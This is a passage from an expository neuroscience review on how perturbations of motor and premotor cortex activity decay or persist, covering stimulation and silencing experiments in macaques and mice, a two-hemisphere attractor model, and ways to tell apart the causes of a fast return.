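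They trained two more macaques on the same task and stimulated through a single electrode with 333 current pulses per second, usually for 200 ms. A probe a few millimetres away recorded the response. In some sessions, mostly those with the electrode in the primary motor cortex, stimulation in mid-reach visibly deflected the hand.

Part of the response was a parallel shift like the one that light had caused. But in many sessions, the states for different reach directions and stimulation times also moved closer together. The researchers measured this with a *contraction factor*, the variance between states with stimulation divided by the variance without it. Suppose the states for a left and a right reach lie at −1 and +1 along some latent direction. A contraction factor of 0.64 would move them to −0.8 and +0.8. Unlike a parallel shift, this moves the two states in opposite directions, along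 a direction that the task uses.

The contraction outlasted the stimulation by hundreds of milliseconds. In the primary motor cortex, it accounted for 63% of the variance between sessions in how much hand velocity changed. The length of the overall displacement did not predict the behavioural effect. In the premotor cortex, the relation between contraction and behaviour was weaker and not statistically significant.

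The researchers then took the part of the response in the last 10 ms of stimulation that a parallel shift could not explain, and projected it into the task-dynamics space of a model fitted to unstimulated trials. From this starting point, the model predicted the next 200 ms of recovery well in most datasets. It did better than versions with shuffled dynamics, which assigned the same time constants to the wrong patterns. The recovery was therefore slow in the way that the normal dynamics implied, which is hard to reconcile with a quick return to an imposed path.

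These results call for caution for two reasons. First, in 15 of the 21 sessions, each pulse of current overloaded the recording amplifier for less than a millisecond, and the researchers had to correct for the missed spikes. Second, stimulation may have changed the input to motor cortex as well as its activity. O'Shea and colleagues mention that the current may activate axons arriving from the thalamus, and a deflected arm sends back different sensory signals. They therefore describe the measured dynamics as probably belonging to motor cortex and thalamus together.

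### Activity that recovers along the decision dimension

Experiments on motor planning in mice seem at first to show the opposite. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced one hemisphere of premotor cortex while mice held a planned movement in memory. The activity that drives that movement then returned quickly and selectively. *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, a seminar abstract on such experiments, uses the term “dimension-specific computation” for the idea that a small change in one dimension may matter more to a computation than a large change in another.

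In the mice, activity along the dimension that carried the plan recovered after being displaced, whereas a line attractor would have preserved the displacement. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes perturbations in the same area after which activity either quickly returned to its original side of a decision axis or switched to the other side. It interprets these dynamics as two discrete stable states shaped by outside input.

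In Li and colleagues' experiment, the other hemisphere restored the plan in the silenced one. When they silenced both sides, the plan did not come back. When they cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres, each side could still hold a plan on its own.

A model with two variables reproduces all three results. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the plan in each hemisphere, and let each receive 1.5 times the hyperbolic tangent of its own value plus 0.5 times that of the other:

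τ dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 1.5 tanh(x₁) + 0.5 tanh(x₂)

with the same equation for x₂ after swapping the subscripts. One stable state has both variables at 1.92. Holding x₁ at zero lets x₂ fall to 1.29, where its own feedback sustains it. After x₁ is free again, input from x₂ brings it back to 90% of its original value in about 4τ. If both are held at zero, nothing is left to restore the plan, and noise decides which way the network goes. Without the link between them, each can stay at 1.29 by itself.

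Silencing x₁ removes activity from the direction that stores the plan, so the perturbation overlaps strongly with the selection vectors. An experimenter who recorded only that hemisphere would still see activity recover within a few multiples of τ and could conclude that the perturbation had missed those vectors.

Recovery could also come from a loop through the thalamus rather than from the other hemisphere. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* describes a model in which such a loop corrects errors during preparation, mainly along directions that would affect the upcoming movement. The model therefore also predicts selective recovery along those directions, which the paper notes agrees with the results in mice. In such a circuit, the perturbations that would most affect the movement may fade fastest.

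A slow dimension need not depend on synaptic feedback either. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues studied a line attractor that represents aggressiveness in the mouse hypothalamus. They edited genes in particular cell types and imaged the cells' activity, and showed that the attractor depends on *neuropeptides*, small proteins that neurons release as signals. In a later perspective, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) argue that approximate line attractors may encode both the intensity and the duration of such states.

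If a chemical signal takes ten seconds to clear, a pulse that releases it can affect activity for ten seconds even in neurons with no recurrent synapses. The selection vectors of the synaptic connections would then not be enough to predict which perturbations should fade.

### Low-variance directions that bias decisions

O'Shea and colleagues found that a high-variance direction can have almost no effect. The preprint *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* (2025) reports, conversely, that low-variance directions steer the outcome.

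The researchers fitted a recurrent network to recordings from the premotor cortex and motor thalamus of mice performing a delayed-response task. They divided the activity into *coding dimensions*, such as the one separating the two choices, and *residual dimensions*, which contain the rest. Perturbing the model's residual dimensions reliably changed its choices, while perturbing the choice dimension had little effect, even though activity along it strongly encoded the upcoming decision. The residual activity drove transient growth across about ten dimensions before the network settled into one of its discrete states. When the mice made errors, the activity had shifted mainly along residual dimensions.

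An activity dimension that is unrelated to the task may not be orthogonal to the selection vectors. The result would follow if m and n were unrelated, as in the Go-Nogo network, and m lay along the choice dimension while n lay along a residual one.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. O'Shea and colleagues expect an untargeted perturbation to miss a small sensitive subspace, and the 2025 preprint places such a subspace largely among the low-variance directions. A random pulse could therefore miss the subspace that a deliberately aimed pulse would hit. The studies may still differ on how likely a random pulse is to have little effect, because even a small accidental overlap with the sensitive subspace can matter in a network that amplifies strongly.

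O'Shea and colleagues perturbed brains, whereas the 2025 preprint reports perturbations of a fitted model. The residual effects still need a direct test in mice, because a network can match another's activity but not its responses to perturbation, as Zhang's twin networks did. Zhang notes that in real experiments, stimulating neurons chosen at random or for their task selectivity often has weak or counter-intuitive effects. This fits the residual effects, and one would expect it if selectivity were a poor guide to the selection vectors.

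### Telling the causes of a fast return apart

At least five mechanisms could make a perturbation disappear quickly, and each calls for a different control experiment.

| Cause of the fast return | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The perturbation misses the selection vectors | Decay at an independently measured single-neuron time constant, unchanged when the recurrent connections are weaker |
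| Negative feedback opposes it | Decay faster than the single-neuron time constant |
| Excitation and inhibition amplify it and then cancel | A brief response of both cell types that depends on the strength of inhibition |
| Another area restores the activity | No recovery when the experimenter silences that area too |
| Outside input imposes the path | Fast return in every direction, including those that change behaviour |

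Li and colleagues controlled for a second area by silencing both hemispheres, and O'Shea and colleagues used electrical stimulation to address the imposed path. Neither study compared the decay of the perturbation with the time constants of the same neurons in isolation, which would be the most direct test of the prediction for orthogonal perturbations.

Such a test would also need perturbations in many different directions, and current methods offer few. At one of O'Shea and colleagues' sites in the primary motor cortex, a single pattern accounted for 73% of the variance in the response to light, so repeating the pulse mostly repeated the same displacement. Moving the light changes the direction, but the experimenter doesn't choose the new one and can't reliably predict it from which cells receive the stimulus. In the thalamic model, simulated light excites 60% of the inhibitory neurons,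 yet many of those neurons fire less because the rest of the network responds at the same time.

Recordings made before any stimulation might help experimenters choose more informative sites. Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, recorded from 96 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of resting monkeys and estimated how strongly the neurons near each electrode influenced the others. Their method relies on the fact that if A drives B, A's activity can be partly reconstructed from B's history. They then stimulated single electrodes with weak currents for 120 ms. The effects were strong, varied across electrodes, and tended to be larger at the targets predicted from the resting activity, even after the researchers controlled for distance.

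The comparison covered firing before stimulation and after it ended, so the method can rank sites by their lasting influence but does not give a decay time. Each electrode picks up a cluster of neurons, and the array samples only a small fraction of the circuit. Even so, an experimenter could use the ranking to pick sites with low and high predicted influence, displace activity by the same amount at each, and compare how quickly it returns.
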